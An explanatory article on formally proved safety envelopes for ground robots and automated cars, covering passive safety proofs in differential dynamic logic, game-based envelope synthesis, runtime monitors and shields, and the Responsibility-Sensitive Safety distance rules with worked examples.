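# Formally derived safety envelopes for automated vehicles and mobile robots among people

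## What a safety envelope is and why it can be read as a game

A safety envelope is a mathematically proven rule for which states and actions leave an automated vehicle or mobile robot able to avoid causing a collision, whatever others do within assumed limits on their speed, braking and reaction time. The guarantee holds only while people stay within those limits. The two most developed cases are for ground robots and cars. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives machine-checked proofs for ground robots. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for cars.

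### Why no robot can promise never to be hit

A delivery robot that meets a person in a corridor can slow down, stop or back away, but it cannot keep the person from walking into it. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) gives the general argument. If the robot knows only the person's top walking speed, it can be certain of avoiding contact only by treating every point the person could reach as possibly occupied, and that region grows with time. At 2 metres per second, someone in the middle of a 40-metre corridor could be anywhere in it after ten seconds. From then on, no spot in the corridor is certain to be free, so a planner that accepts only paths that stay collision-free forever will find none.

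Stronger assumptions would make the promise achievable. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) mentions an older result that a robot can always escape if its top speed is a certain multiple of everyone else's, but adds that such assumptions rarely hold in the real world. Probabilistic predictions of where people will walk are more realistic, but with them a robot can only make collisions unlikely. Fraichard recommends guaranteeing less over guaranteeing nothing.

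Cars have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a highway with other cars on all sides. The car cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it in the parking lot.

Both cases therefore replace "no collision" with "no collision that the vehicle causes", so much depends on what counts as causing one. Mitsch and colleagues blame a robot whenever it hits something stationary. With moving obstacles, their basic requirement is passive safety, meaning that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. RSS starts instead from the duty of care in tort law, under which a driver may make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave. A driver who runs into the car ahead is normally responsible, but not if that car was rolling backwards down a hill. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022)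 gives a more extreme exception, in which a comet brings the car in front to an instant stop and the car behind is not at fault.

The weaker promise still allows some collisions, since a robot that stops in a busy doorway and gets hit there has kept it. But it gives a stronger guarantee when everyone keeps it. Bouraine and colleagues prove that two passively safe robots can never collide while either is moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the name "utopia" for the matching result for cars, which is that no accidents happen if everyone complies.

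### The vehicle against everyone else

A guarantee that holds whatever others do within the assumed limits can be described in terms of a two-player game. In each round of the corridor game, the robot picks an acceleration and a direction, the person picks any velocity up to the assumed top speed, and both move for a fraction of a second. The robot loses if the two touch while the robot is moving. A winning strategy is a way of choosing the robot's moves so that it never loses, whatever the person picks. The envelope is the winning region, the set of states from which such a strategy exists.

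Reading a safety envelope as a game does not require assuming that the person is hostile. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) illustrates this with two film robots. WALL-E is collecting trash when EVE turns up, and he knows neither her program nor her goal, so the only safe assumption is that she might do anything she is physically capable of. Platzer calls this analytic competition because it comes from the worst-case analysis, unlike the true competition of robot football.

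The same idea underlies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that computes safe sets by solving a game over continuous motion. In this game, the opponent sees the vehicle's move before replying. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that real disturbances don't react in this way, but one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the move the vehicle has just made.

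The assumed limits are the rules that bind the opponent, so they also determine the vehicle's freedom of action, called the envelope's permissiveness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show the trade-off with the hardest braking that a car expects from the car ahead. Assuming a higher value covers more of what real cars can do but requires longer gaps. If the value is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. A low value lets traffic flow, but the safety proof no longer holds if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed.

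Permissiveness also depends on what the rule requires of the vehicle. A rule that allows a lane change only into a gap so large that no one else has to adjust is safe, but it would leave a car stuck in its lane for most of rush hour. For learning agents, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the most permissive safe strategy as the one that allows the largest set of actions in every state.

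### Fallback, monitor, shield and progress

The fallback manoeuvre makes it possible to win for ever without looking infinitely far ahead. It is an action, usually braking to a stop, that the proof shows is always available inside the envelope. A plane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to circle. In the scheme of Bouraine and colleagues, before the robot commits to a new action, the software checks that the next time step is free of contact and that a contact-free braking path starts from wherever the robot will then be. If no new action passes, the robot follows the braking path it already has from the previous check. Bouraine and colleagues prove that a robot which starts at rest and works this way always has a permissible action. It has to look ahead only as far as its longest braking time.

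All of this concerns a model of the robot and its surroundings, so a safety proof applies to the physical machine only to the extent that the model is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses. A runtime monitor therefore compares measurements and chosen actions with the proved model during operation. If the model assumes that people walk no faster than 2 metres per second and the sensors show somebody covering 1.5 metres in half a second, the monitor reports that the assumption has failed.

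ModelPlex, a method for deriving such monitors from a verified model, places the monitor between the controller and the actuators, where it can veto a decision and trigger the fallback. A bad control decision is harmless if the monitor catches it before it reaches the actuators, according to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). But the monitor can detect that a person is moving too fast only once they are already doing so, and braking may then come too late.

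A shield enforces a safety envelope on a learned agent. It lets the agent's action through if the action lies in the envelope and otherwise replaces it. For example, if a learned driver proposes to accelerate towards a crossing and could no longer stop in time at the higher speed, the shield sends a braking command instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes shields by solving a game between the agent and its environment, on a simplified model with finitely many states (602 in its running example). The shield can either restrict the agent's options before it chooses or correct its choice afterwards. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the standard method, which is to build the game graph, compute the most permissive winning strategy, and then fix a safe replacement for every action outside that strategy.

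Hasuo fits RSS into a similar arrangement, the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives while the RSS condition holds, and a decision module switches to a simple braking controller when the condition is about to fail. Safety then depends only on the decision module and the simple controller, so nobody has to analyse the complex controller, which may be a neural network.

A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety, so progress, the property that the vehicle eventually reaches its destination, needs a separate proof. Mitsch and colleagues prove progress for robots that have to reach waypoints and pass through intersections.

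### Hybrid programs and the two operators

Computers decide in steps, while bodies move continuously. A hybrid model contains both. Differential dynamic logic, the language of the ground-robot proofs, writes such a model as a small program. For the corridor its outline is

(person ; robot ; motion)*

where the semicolon means "and then" and the star means "repeat any number of times". The person part assigns an arbitrary velocity and then tests that it is within the assumed limit. The robot part offers a choice: brake, stay put if already stopped, or accelerate on a new course if a safety test succeeds. The motion part lets positions and speeds follow their differential equations for at most one reaction delay. All the limits are symbols, so a single proof covers every value of top speed, braking power and delay.

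The logic has two operators for stating what such a program achieves. Write α for the program and G for a condition.

- [α]G means that G holds after all runs of α. Safety takes this form: however the person walks, and however often the loop repeats, there is no contact while the robot moves.
- ⟨α⟩G means that G holds after some run of α. Progress takes this form, because it is enough that the robot has a way to reach the goal.

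Some properties need both operators. Passive friendly safety requires passive safety and also that the robot leave the other party enough room to stop. After every run of the robot's program, the other party's program must have at least one run that ends in a stop without contact.

"All runs" covers the robot's choices as well as the person's, so the guarantee holds for any controller that sticks to options that pass the test, however well or badly it chooses among them. Braking requires no test in these models, so the robot always has a permitted move.

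Differential dynamic logic has no way for two players to respond to each other. Platzer's differential game logic adds this with one new operator, which swaps the roles of the two players, Angel and Demon. The formula ⟨α⟩G now means that Angel has a strategy to reach G whatever Demon does. Without the swap operator, one player makes every choice and, as *CESAR* (2023) points out, the games coincide with the programs of differential dynamic logic.

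One of Platzer's examples shows why alternation matters. EVE starts near WALL-E at the same speed and wants to stay near him. In each round, he accelerates or brakes, then she does one or the other, and then he decides how long they move before the next round. She can win by copying him, which she could not do if she had to choose first. Platzer handles a third party, such as the environment, by adding it to the opponent's side. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) extends the logic to three players.

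### How the two main cases relate to games

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) computes envelopes directly from games written in differential game logic. Its algorithm gives each decision point a formula describing states from which the controller can still win, and the envelope permits exactly the actions that lead to those states. The controller can pursue other aims within the envelope, such as saving fuel while a train keeps to its speed limit. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to the same kind of task.

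Neither of the two main cases was derived this way. Mitsch and colleagues used differential dynamic logic, which has no alternating players, and modeled an obstacle that may move in any way up to a speed bound. They worked out the test for whether the robot may accelerate by reasoning about how far robot and obstacle can travel before the robot stops, then proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera that the test suffices. In game terms, they proposed the strategy themselves and used a machine-checked proof to confirm that it wins.

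Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived RSS by hand in 2017. For one car following another, the worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as assumed while the rear car speeds up throughout its response time. They calculated the gap this requires and showed by induction over time that a car that reacts as prescribed never hits the one ahead. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) recasts RSS and several rival concepts as games between two vehicles. In the RSS game, each car's only available action is its prescribed braking, so there is nothing to optimise and the outcome can be calculated directly.

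A solver searches through the other driver's options, whereas RSS depends on a human argument that one option is the worst. That argument is easy on a single lane, where Hasuo calls the worst choices obvious. But he warns that nobody had mechanised the existing RSS proofs, and that human error is easy to imagine in more complicated scenes. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) gives another reason to move beyond pen-and-paper proofs: each driving scenario needs its own derivation. The paper uses a program logic built for these derivations.

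### What each kind of evidence can answer

A proof can establish that the vehicle stays safe if the model is right, but not that the model is realistic, as Mitsch and colleagues state. Checking whether it is realistic requires records of what people do, such as naturalistic driving data, which researchers collect in ordinary traffic without instructing the drivers. These data can show how often people brake harder or react more slowly than the model assumes.

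Simulations and closed-course tests instead check whether an envelope works once it is running in software, with sensors and brakes attached. They can expose faults but cannot show that none remain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out a further weakness of simulation. A simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one driving policy may miss them for another, because the new policy may behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

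Crash records and street observations show what happened to vehicles in service, including the effects of anything the model left out. This evidence is limited because serious crashes are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put human driving at about one fatal accident per million hours and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. They estimate that demonstrating this on the road would take some 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software. Standards, regulations and company documents can establish which rules and limits institutions have adopted, and how manufacturers say they use them. Recordings are still needed to determine whether road users stay within those limits.

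## Proofs for ground robots that stop before contact

Roboticists defined passive safety several years before anyone proved it by machine. *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009) introduced passive safety and passive friendly safety. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) adopted passive safety for robots that see only part of an unknown environment. According to Mitsch and colleagues, the 2012 paper considered the robot's motion dynamics only in simulation.

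Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer published the first machine-checked proofs of both properties in 2013, in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*. Their later article with David Vogelbacher adds the progress proofs and a property for robots with a limited view.

The controller in these proofs is modelled on the dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method for steering wheeled robots along circular arcs. The algorithm first discards every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle. It then picks the remaining combination that best serves the robot's goal. Only the first step matters for safety, but in the original algorithm that step ignored the robot's reaction time and treated obstacles as stationary.

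### Four properties

Mitsch and colleagues prove four safety properties, which differ in how much the robot promises and in how much it assumes about others.

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is moving | Top speed V |
| Passive friendly safety | While moving, it also keeps enough distance for the other party to stop | Top speed V, weakest braking bₒ, longest reaction time τ |
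| Passive orientation safety | While moving, it touches nothing that was visible when it chose its course, and it stays within the area it could see | Top speed V; anyone outside its view keeps clear |

Passive safety assumes little about how people move. A person in the model can reverse direction on the spot or go from standing to full speed instantly, and the robot does not predict where they are heading. They can also change direction any number of times between two of the robot's decisions. Mitsch and colleagues proved this last case separately and found that it requires no extra distance.

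### The passive distance, term by term

Before the robot may speed up or choose a new curve, it must pass a distance test. The worst case is a head-on approach, in which the robot drives at speed v and the person walks at the assumed top speed V. The robot can brake at b and accelerate at A, and up to ε seconds may pass between decisions. For example, suppose v = V = 1 m/s, A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s.

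The robot needs v/b seconds and v²/2b metres to brake to a stop, here 1 second and 0.50 metres. The person keeps walking during that second and covers another V·v/b metres, here 1.00 metre.

The remaining term covers the reaction delay. If the robot decides to accelerate, it may be ε seconds before it can decide to brake. In that time the robot travels εv + Aε²/2 and the person εV. The robot is also going faster by Aε when it starts to brake, so it takes longer to stop, and this closes the gap by A/b times the same amount again. The delay therefore costs (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)), or 0.20 metres. The full test is

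distance > v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

and the example needs 1.70 metres.

Setting V to zero gives the test for static safety, which needs only 0.60 metres. The other 1.10 metres are what the person can walk in the 1.1 seconds before the robot is certain to have stopped. (The table of passive distances in the Mitsch and colleagues preprint repeats the static values by mistake.)

The formula can also be solved for speed, to find how fast the robot may be going and still pass the test at a given clearance. The preprint uses 1.25 metres for a corridor and 0.25 metres for a doorway. With the example's brakes and reaction delay, the formula gives these values:

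| Assumed top speed of others | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Robot's top speed, 1.25 m clear | Robot's top speed, 0.25 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.48 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 1.70 m | 0.77 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 2.80 m | 0.45 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

A robot that can pass a doorpost at 0.61 m/s must move very slowly past a person standing in the same place, because that person might start walking. Some robots could not start moving at all. One with A = b = 2 m/s² and a reaction delay of 0.1 seconds needs 0.42 metres of clearance even from a standstill if people may move at 2 m/s.

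The proof holds for every value of V, so V has to be chosen from measurements of how fast people walk and run. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that it could come from a statistical bound, such as the two-standard-deviation range of observed speeds, but the guarantee then becomes probabilistic. If speeds followed a normal distribution, about 2 people in 100 would move faster than that bound.

Using a single V for all obstacles also wastes space, because walls don't move. A further proof therefore covers any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed. In the example, the robot could then pass a wall at 0.60 metres while keeping 1.70 metres from a person. But safety then depends on the software that tells people from walls, because if it mistakes a person for a wall, the robot could pass that person at only 0.60 metres.

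### The loop invariant

The robot repeats its cycle of deciding and moving indefinitely, so no proof can go through the cycles one at a time. Mitsch and colleagues use induction instead. They look for a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single cycle can break. For passive safety it is

if the robot is moving, then distance > v²/2b + V·v/b

which is the distance test without the reaction term. It means that the robot could still stop in time if it braked now.

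The proof has three parts. First, the invariant must hold at the start, which is easy to show because the robot starts at rest. Second, if the invariant holds before a cycle, it must hold afterwards. Third, the invariant must imply safety, which it does because whenever it holds, a moving robot is at a positive distance from every obstacle and so is not touching any.

The second part takes most of the effort and has to cover each of the robot's options. If the robot brakes, the gap shrinks, but the distance it needs shrinks at least as fast. If it stays stopped, the invariant holds trivially. If it accelerates, it must first have passed the distance test, and the example shows why the test is sufficient. Suppose the gap is exactly at the limit, 1.7025 metres. After 0.05 seconds of acceleration, the robot has moved 0.05125 metres and the person 0.05 metres, which leaves 1.60125 metres. The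 robot is now travelling at 1.05 m/s, and the distance it needs at that speed is 1.05²/2 + 1.05, also 1.60125 metres. Any gap above the limit therefore still satisfies the invariant one cycle later, and the robot can then brake.

This calculation is for a straight line, but the robots in the model drive along arcs. Describing an arc with sines and cosines would lead to arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general, so the model stores the robot's direction as a pair of numbers that change according to differential equations. The proof shows, without solving these equations, that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position whose half-width is the distance it has driven. The person stays inside a square around their own previous position, with half-width V times the elapsed time. The remaining conditions are polynomial inequalities, which a computer can decide.

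The squares make the envelope less permissive. The test compares the required distance with the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so a person standing diagonally from the robot may have to be up to √2 times as far away, or 2.41 metres in the example. The test is even more restrictive on tight turns. The preprint by Mitsch and colleagues describes a robot that drives 4 metres in one reaction delay, but on such a small circle that it never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started. The basic test would still count the full 4 metres. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a refined version that lets the robot measure the obstacle's distance from the circle instead.

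Another refinement makes the robot's motion less jerky. The basic robot can only accelerate fully, brake fully or stand still, so in the example it must brake fully whenever the gap is between 1.50 and 1.70 metres. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that tests the acceleration the robot is about to apply, which lets it keep a constant speed as long as the gap exceeds 1.60 metres.

For passive safety, the researchers wrote 12 lines of hints, mainly the invariants, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X expanded them into 51,956 elementary steps in under five minutes. This proves that, in the model, no sequence of choices by the robot and the person, however long, leads to contact while the robot is moving.

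### Leaving the other party room to stop

A passively safe robot may stop directly in the path of someone who can no longer avoid it. The model doesn't include the robot's weight or edges, or what happens to a person who trips over it, so estimating how badly such a collision would hurt someone requires injury data.

Passive friendly safety deals with part of this problem. It assumes that the other party notices the robot, reacts within τ seconds and then brakes at bₒ or harder. From top speed, they travel up to τV before reacting and V²/2bₒ while braking. The robot adds both to its distance test:

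distance > v²/2b + V·v/b + V²/2bₒ + τV + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

With bₒ = 1 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, each new term is 0.50 metres, and the distance in the example rises to 2.70 metres. The braking term grows with the square of V, so at an assumed top speed of 2 m/s the total is 5.80 metres.

This is a severe restriction in tight spaces. The example robot needs at least 1.10 metres of clearance to start moving, so it could never go through the doorway with a person nearby. In the corridor, with 1.25 metres clear, its top speed would be 0.13 m/s.

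The proof also has to show that the extra room the robot must leave is enough for the other party to avoid a collision. Mitsch and colleagues prove this as an "after some run" claim: if the distance is greater than V²/2bₒ + τV, the other party has at least one course of action that brings them to a stop without touching the robot. If they don't take it, they are to blame for any collision under the model. The "all runs" operator would not work here, because it would require every possible behaviour of the other party to end without contact, and they can simply keep walking.

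This claim would be trivial for the person in the passive model, who can stop instantly. The proof therefore uses a second, more realistic model of the other party, who has to brake gradually and can make a new decision only every τ seconds. This model also keeps their direction fixed, because otherwise the robot could satisfy the requirement by forcing a car at a crossing to swerve into another lane. The proof then shows that the other party stops after finitely many rounds of braking, since each round reduces their speed by at least τbₒ.

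The stronger guarantee therefore rests on three assumed limits instead of one, and the two new ones depend on a person's attention as well as their physical ability. Someone looking at a phone may need 1.5 seconds to react instead of 0.5, and the robot would then have to keep 3.70 metres away instead of 2.70 to leave them enough room.

### Robots that cannot see behind them

Passive safety can force a robot to stop when driving on would be better. If someone is close behind it, the distance test fails in every direction, including those that lead away from the person. A robot without rear sensors cannot run the test.

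Passive orientation safety therefore makes the robot responsible only for what it can see. It keeps the usual passive distance from visible obstacles. It must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its course, because something may be standing just outside. For a field of view with angle γ and a curve of radius r, this second condition is

γ|r| > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

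The left side is the length of the arc within view, and the right side is the static stopping distance. At 1 m/s with a 60-degree view, the example robot must not turn on a radius of less than 0.58 metres.

Mitsch and colleagues recommend this property for structured places such as roads with lanes, where others can tell which way a vehicle is facing and what it can see. If everyone takes responsibility for the 180 degrees in front of them, nobody collides. But two robots side by side with very narrow forward views could still hit each other where their paths cross.

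The condition constrains the sensors' angle of view but not their range. On a nearly straight course r is very large, so the robot always meets the condition, even if its sensors reach only half a metre. An obstacle beyond that range counts as invisible, and hitting it would not violate the property. Designers therefore have to ensure separately that the sensor range is at least the robot's stopping distance.

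### Margins for sensor and actuator error

The proofs so far apply to a robot that measures its position and speed exactly and whose brakes do what the controller commands. Mitsch and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time and prove passive safety again for each case.

- If the measured position can be wrong by up to Δp, the robot adds Δp to the distance.
- If the measured speed can be wrong by up to Δv, the robot uses the measured speed plus Δv throughout the formula.
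- If the brakes may deliver only a fraction Δa of the requested deceleration, the robot replaces b with b·Δa throughout.

In the example, a position error of 10 centimetres raises the distance from 1.70 to 1.80 metres, and a speed error of 0.1 m/s raises it to 1.92 metres. Brakes that may deliver only 80 per cent of their nominal force raise it to 2.10 metres. The last case assumes the worst conditions for both acceleration and braking, in which the robot accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch.

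These are hard bounds, and the proofs do not depend on how likely each error within them is. If a position estimate is usually accurate to a centimetre but occasionally jumps by a metre, its error bound must be a full metre.

All three terms concern the robot itself. The method handles errors in an obstacle's position by enlarging the obstacle in the robot's map, which also accounts for the robot's width. But no margin protects a person the sensors miss entirely. The distance test is safe only if the robot applies it to everyone nearby, and whether its perception finds everyone has to be determined empirically.

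### Proving that the robot gets somewhere

Progress is often harder to prove than safety, as Mitsch and colleagues note in their work on waypoints and intersections. A person could step in front of the robot each time it found a new path, so any true claim that the robot will make progress has to exclude some human behaviour.

The waypoint proof avoids the problem by having no obstacles. The robot drives in a straight line towards a goal region of width 2Δg and has to stop inside it. The theorem combines both operators: some run takes the robot into the region, and no run takes it out the far side. This is possible only if the robot approaches slowly enough. Its approach speed Vg must satisfy

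Vg·ε + Vg²/2b < 2Δg

so for a region 20 centimetres wide, the example robot has to approach at less than 0.58 m/s. In place of an invariant, the proof uses a quantity that counts down. If the robot could reach the region in n more cycles at its current speed, then after one cycle it needs n − 1.

At the intersection, the robot and one obstacle drive straight towards the same point from different roads. The robot may go first if it would clear the crossing even if the obstacle accelerated all the way. It may also time its arrival to pass behind the obstacle, if it could do so even with the obstacle moving as slowly as the model allows. Otherwise it follows the passive safety rule and waits.

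An obstacle parked on the crossing would block it forever, so the proof assumes that the obstacle never drops below some positive minimum speed. If the obstacle is 5 metres short of the crossing and always moves at 0.5 m/s or more, it passes within 10 seconds, and the robot can then accelerate and cross. Other fairness conditions would work, such as a traffic light that limits how long anyone can occupy the crossing.

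People often break this minimum-speed assumption. When two colleagues stop to talk in a doorway, their speed is zero, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will get through or that it will cross without a collision. The collision guarantee fails because a robot that times its arrival to pass behind an obstacle also relies on the minimum speed. The general proof of passive safety assumes no minimum speed, so it still applies to a robot that keeps to the passive distance test.

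Both theorems show only that the robot can reach its goal, and a badly designed controller might brake forever without violating them. The preprint by Mitsch and colleagues includes stronger versions in which the robot always arrives before a deadline. For a waypoint, the deadline must allow time to reach the approach speed, cover the distance at that speed and stop, plus one reaction delay. If the example robot starts at rest 10 metres from the goal region and approaches at 0.5 m/s, it needs a deadline of just over 21 seconds. This guarantee requires restricting when the controller may brake.

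### Deriving the runtime monitor from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to turn a verified model into a runtime monitor. The monitor checks whether the model could have produced each new set of measurements from the previous one. If so, the safety proof also covers the new state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to RSS, describes this check as finishing the proof at runtime by plugging in concrete measurements.

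Running the model itself would be too slow, since it contains arbitrary choices and differential equations. Most of the work therefore happens in advance. The method starts from an "after some run" claim, which is that some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. KeYmaera X then applies the rules of the logic to this claim until no program is left in it, only arithmetic. The translation follows the structure of the program:

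- An assignment becomes an equation. "Set the acceleration to −b" turns into "the new acceleration equals −b".
- A test becomes a condition that the measurements have to meet.
- A choice between options becomes an "or".

Each step is part of a proof, so the resulting formula is correct by construction. At runtime, the robot's computer only has to insert numbers and evaluate it.

For the passively safe robot, Mitsch and colleagues derive a monitor that checks the controller's decisions. It accepts a decision if the controller applied full braking, stayed at rest without turning, or passed the distance test and accelerated on a curve that fits the current speed. The monitor's distance formula is identical to the model's.

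The monitor checks that the person's measured speed is at most V. This check comes from the line in the model where the person picks any velocity and the program tests it against the limit. The translation drops the arbitrary choice and keeps the limit. If the measured speed is higher than V, the whole formula is false whatever the controller has decided, and the robot switches to its fallback manoeuvre.

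The monitor does not show that the robot's code implements the model correctly in every other respect. Rose Bohrer and colleagues later worked on this problem by generating verified executable programs from proved models (project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*). Their work includes a ground robot that follows waypoints.

In the example, the monitor's warning about a person who breaks the speed limit can come too late. Suppose the robot has just over 1.70 metres of clearance and starts to accelerate, and the person then starts running towards it at 3 m/s. The monitor detects this one reaction delay later and the robot brakes at once, but the gap is already down to 1.50 metres. They collide about 0.4 seconds after braking starts, with the robot still moving at 0.66 m/s.

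## Proofs for cars in traffic: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The passive distance test for ground robots would be impractical on a motorway. A car driving at 100 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² would have to allow for other cars heading straight at it at the same speed. Even with no reaction delay, it would need 193 metres of clearance from each one, including those in the next lane. RSS allows much shorter distances because it assumes more about other drivers, such as how hard the car ahead will brake and how fast a car in the next lane will drift sideways.

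### The five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three conditions for a formal version of the duty of care. It should agree with how people judge careful driving, it should let a car make headway in traffic, and engineers should be able to verify that a car obeys it. Verification is hard because a harmless-looking move can lead, many seconds later, to an accident that the car has caused, and no computer can search every possible future for such accidents. They therefore chose definitions that permit a proof by induction, so a car has to check only its present situation.

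They start from five rules that they regard as common sense:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The rules concern what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call nominal safety, or whether a car makes good decisions when its hardware and software work as intended. Brake failures and software bugs fall under functional safety, which the car industry standard ISO 26262 already covers.

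### The safe distance behind another car

Take a rear car at speed v₁ and a front car at speed v₂ on a single lane. The front car may brake at any moment, but no harder than B. The rear car responds after at most ρ seconds, during which it may still be accelerating at up to A. From then on it brakes at b or harder. (In the paper, B is a_max,brake, b is a_min,brake and A is a_max,accel.)

During the response time, the rear car covers up to v₁ρ + Aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v₁ + Aρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v₁ + Aρ)²/2b. Its whole stopping distance is therefore

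S(v₁) = v₁ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v₁ + Aρ)²/2b

The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by at least v₂²/2B. The gap only has to make up the difference:

safe distance = S(v₁) − v₂²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot collide before they stop. The proof rules out an earlier collision by showing that the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

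This argument needs b to be smaller than B. Suppose instead that a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², and there is no response time. The formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres, but the rear car would close 12.5 metres in the 2.5 seconds before the speeds matched, so it hits the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b for robotic cars, which can brake better than a typical human driver. Anyone who follows that advice has to keep b below B or use a different formula.

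### An example at 100 km/h

If both cars are driving at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), with ρ = 0.6 s, A = 5 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 17.6 metres before it brakes and 78.9 metres while braking, or 96.5 metres in all. The front car covers 48.2 metres, so the safe distance is 48.3 metres. This is close to the rule of thumb German drivers learn, to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h.

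The result is sensitive to every one of the assumed limits:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 57.9 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 96.5 m |
| Rear car is sure of only 5 m/s² | 64.1 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 71.6 m |
| Rear car never accelerates during the response | 32.7 m |

An extra 0.4 seconds of response time adds more than twice as much distance as allowing for a front car that brakes at 10 m/s². Part of the reason is the assumption that the rear car might be accelerating hard when the front car starts to brake, which accounts for 15.5 of the 48.3 metres.

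That assumption also gives some protection when the front car brakes harder than its assumed limit. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² with the rear car 48.3 metres behind. The rear car hits the stationary front car at 39 km/h if it accelerates fully throughout its response time, but stops 6 metres short if it holds its speed during that time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that regulators should set these values, because they amount to a decision about what drivers may assume of each other.

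### Oncoming and neighbouring cars

When two cars approach each other head-on in one lane, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. The car driving against the lane's direction has to brake at b. The other may brake more gently, at a rate the paper calls a_min,brake,correct. If both drive at 50 km/h, the gentler rate is 4 m/s² and the example's other values stay the same, the safe distance is 78 metres.

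The lateral distance has the same form, with sideways speeds and accelerations in place of forward ones. For two cars drifting towards each other, it is the sum of the distances each needs to stop drifting, plus a small margin μ. RSS includes the margin because no driver holds a perfectly straight line, and it ignores wobbles of that size. Suppose sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking at least 0.8 m/s². Two cars holding their lanes then need 9 centimetres plus μ between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 62 centimetres plus μ.

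RSS measures these positions relative to the lane, so that a car following a bend does not count as moving sideways.

### Danger and proper response

Cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. Cars driving side by side on a motorway have an unsafe longitudinal distance, but this is harmless while the lateral distance is safe.

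The danger threshold is the moment at which the second of the two distances becomes unsafe. Which distance that was determines the proper response:

| Distance that became unsafe last | What the cars must do once ρ has passed |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal, same direction | The rear car brakes at b or harder until the distance is safe. The front car brakes no harder than B. |
| Longitudinal, opposite directions | Both brake to a stop, the wrong-way car harder. |
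| Lateral | Both stop their sideways movement towards each other and do not resume it. |

Until ρ has passed, each car must only keep within the acceleration limits.

The second rule, against reckless cutting in, follows from this table. When a car in the next lane starts to cut in just ahead of another, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe and the lateral distance becomes unsafe last. The car cutting in must therefore stop moving sideways, while the other car is holding its lane and has no sideways movement to correct.

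But the driver who is cutting in may continue anyway. The fifth rule then requires the other car to take evasive action if it can find a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends the danger within a set planning time, assuming that the offending car keeps its present acceleration. The manoeuvre must also respect the car's duties towards everyone else and may not involve braking harder than B. Under Mobileye's current description of the rule, the car may cross lane markings if that causes no other collision.

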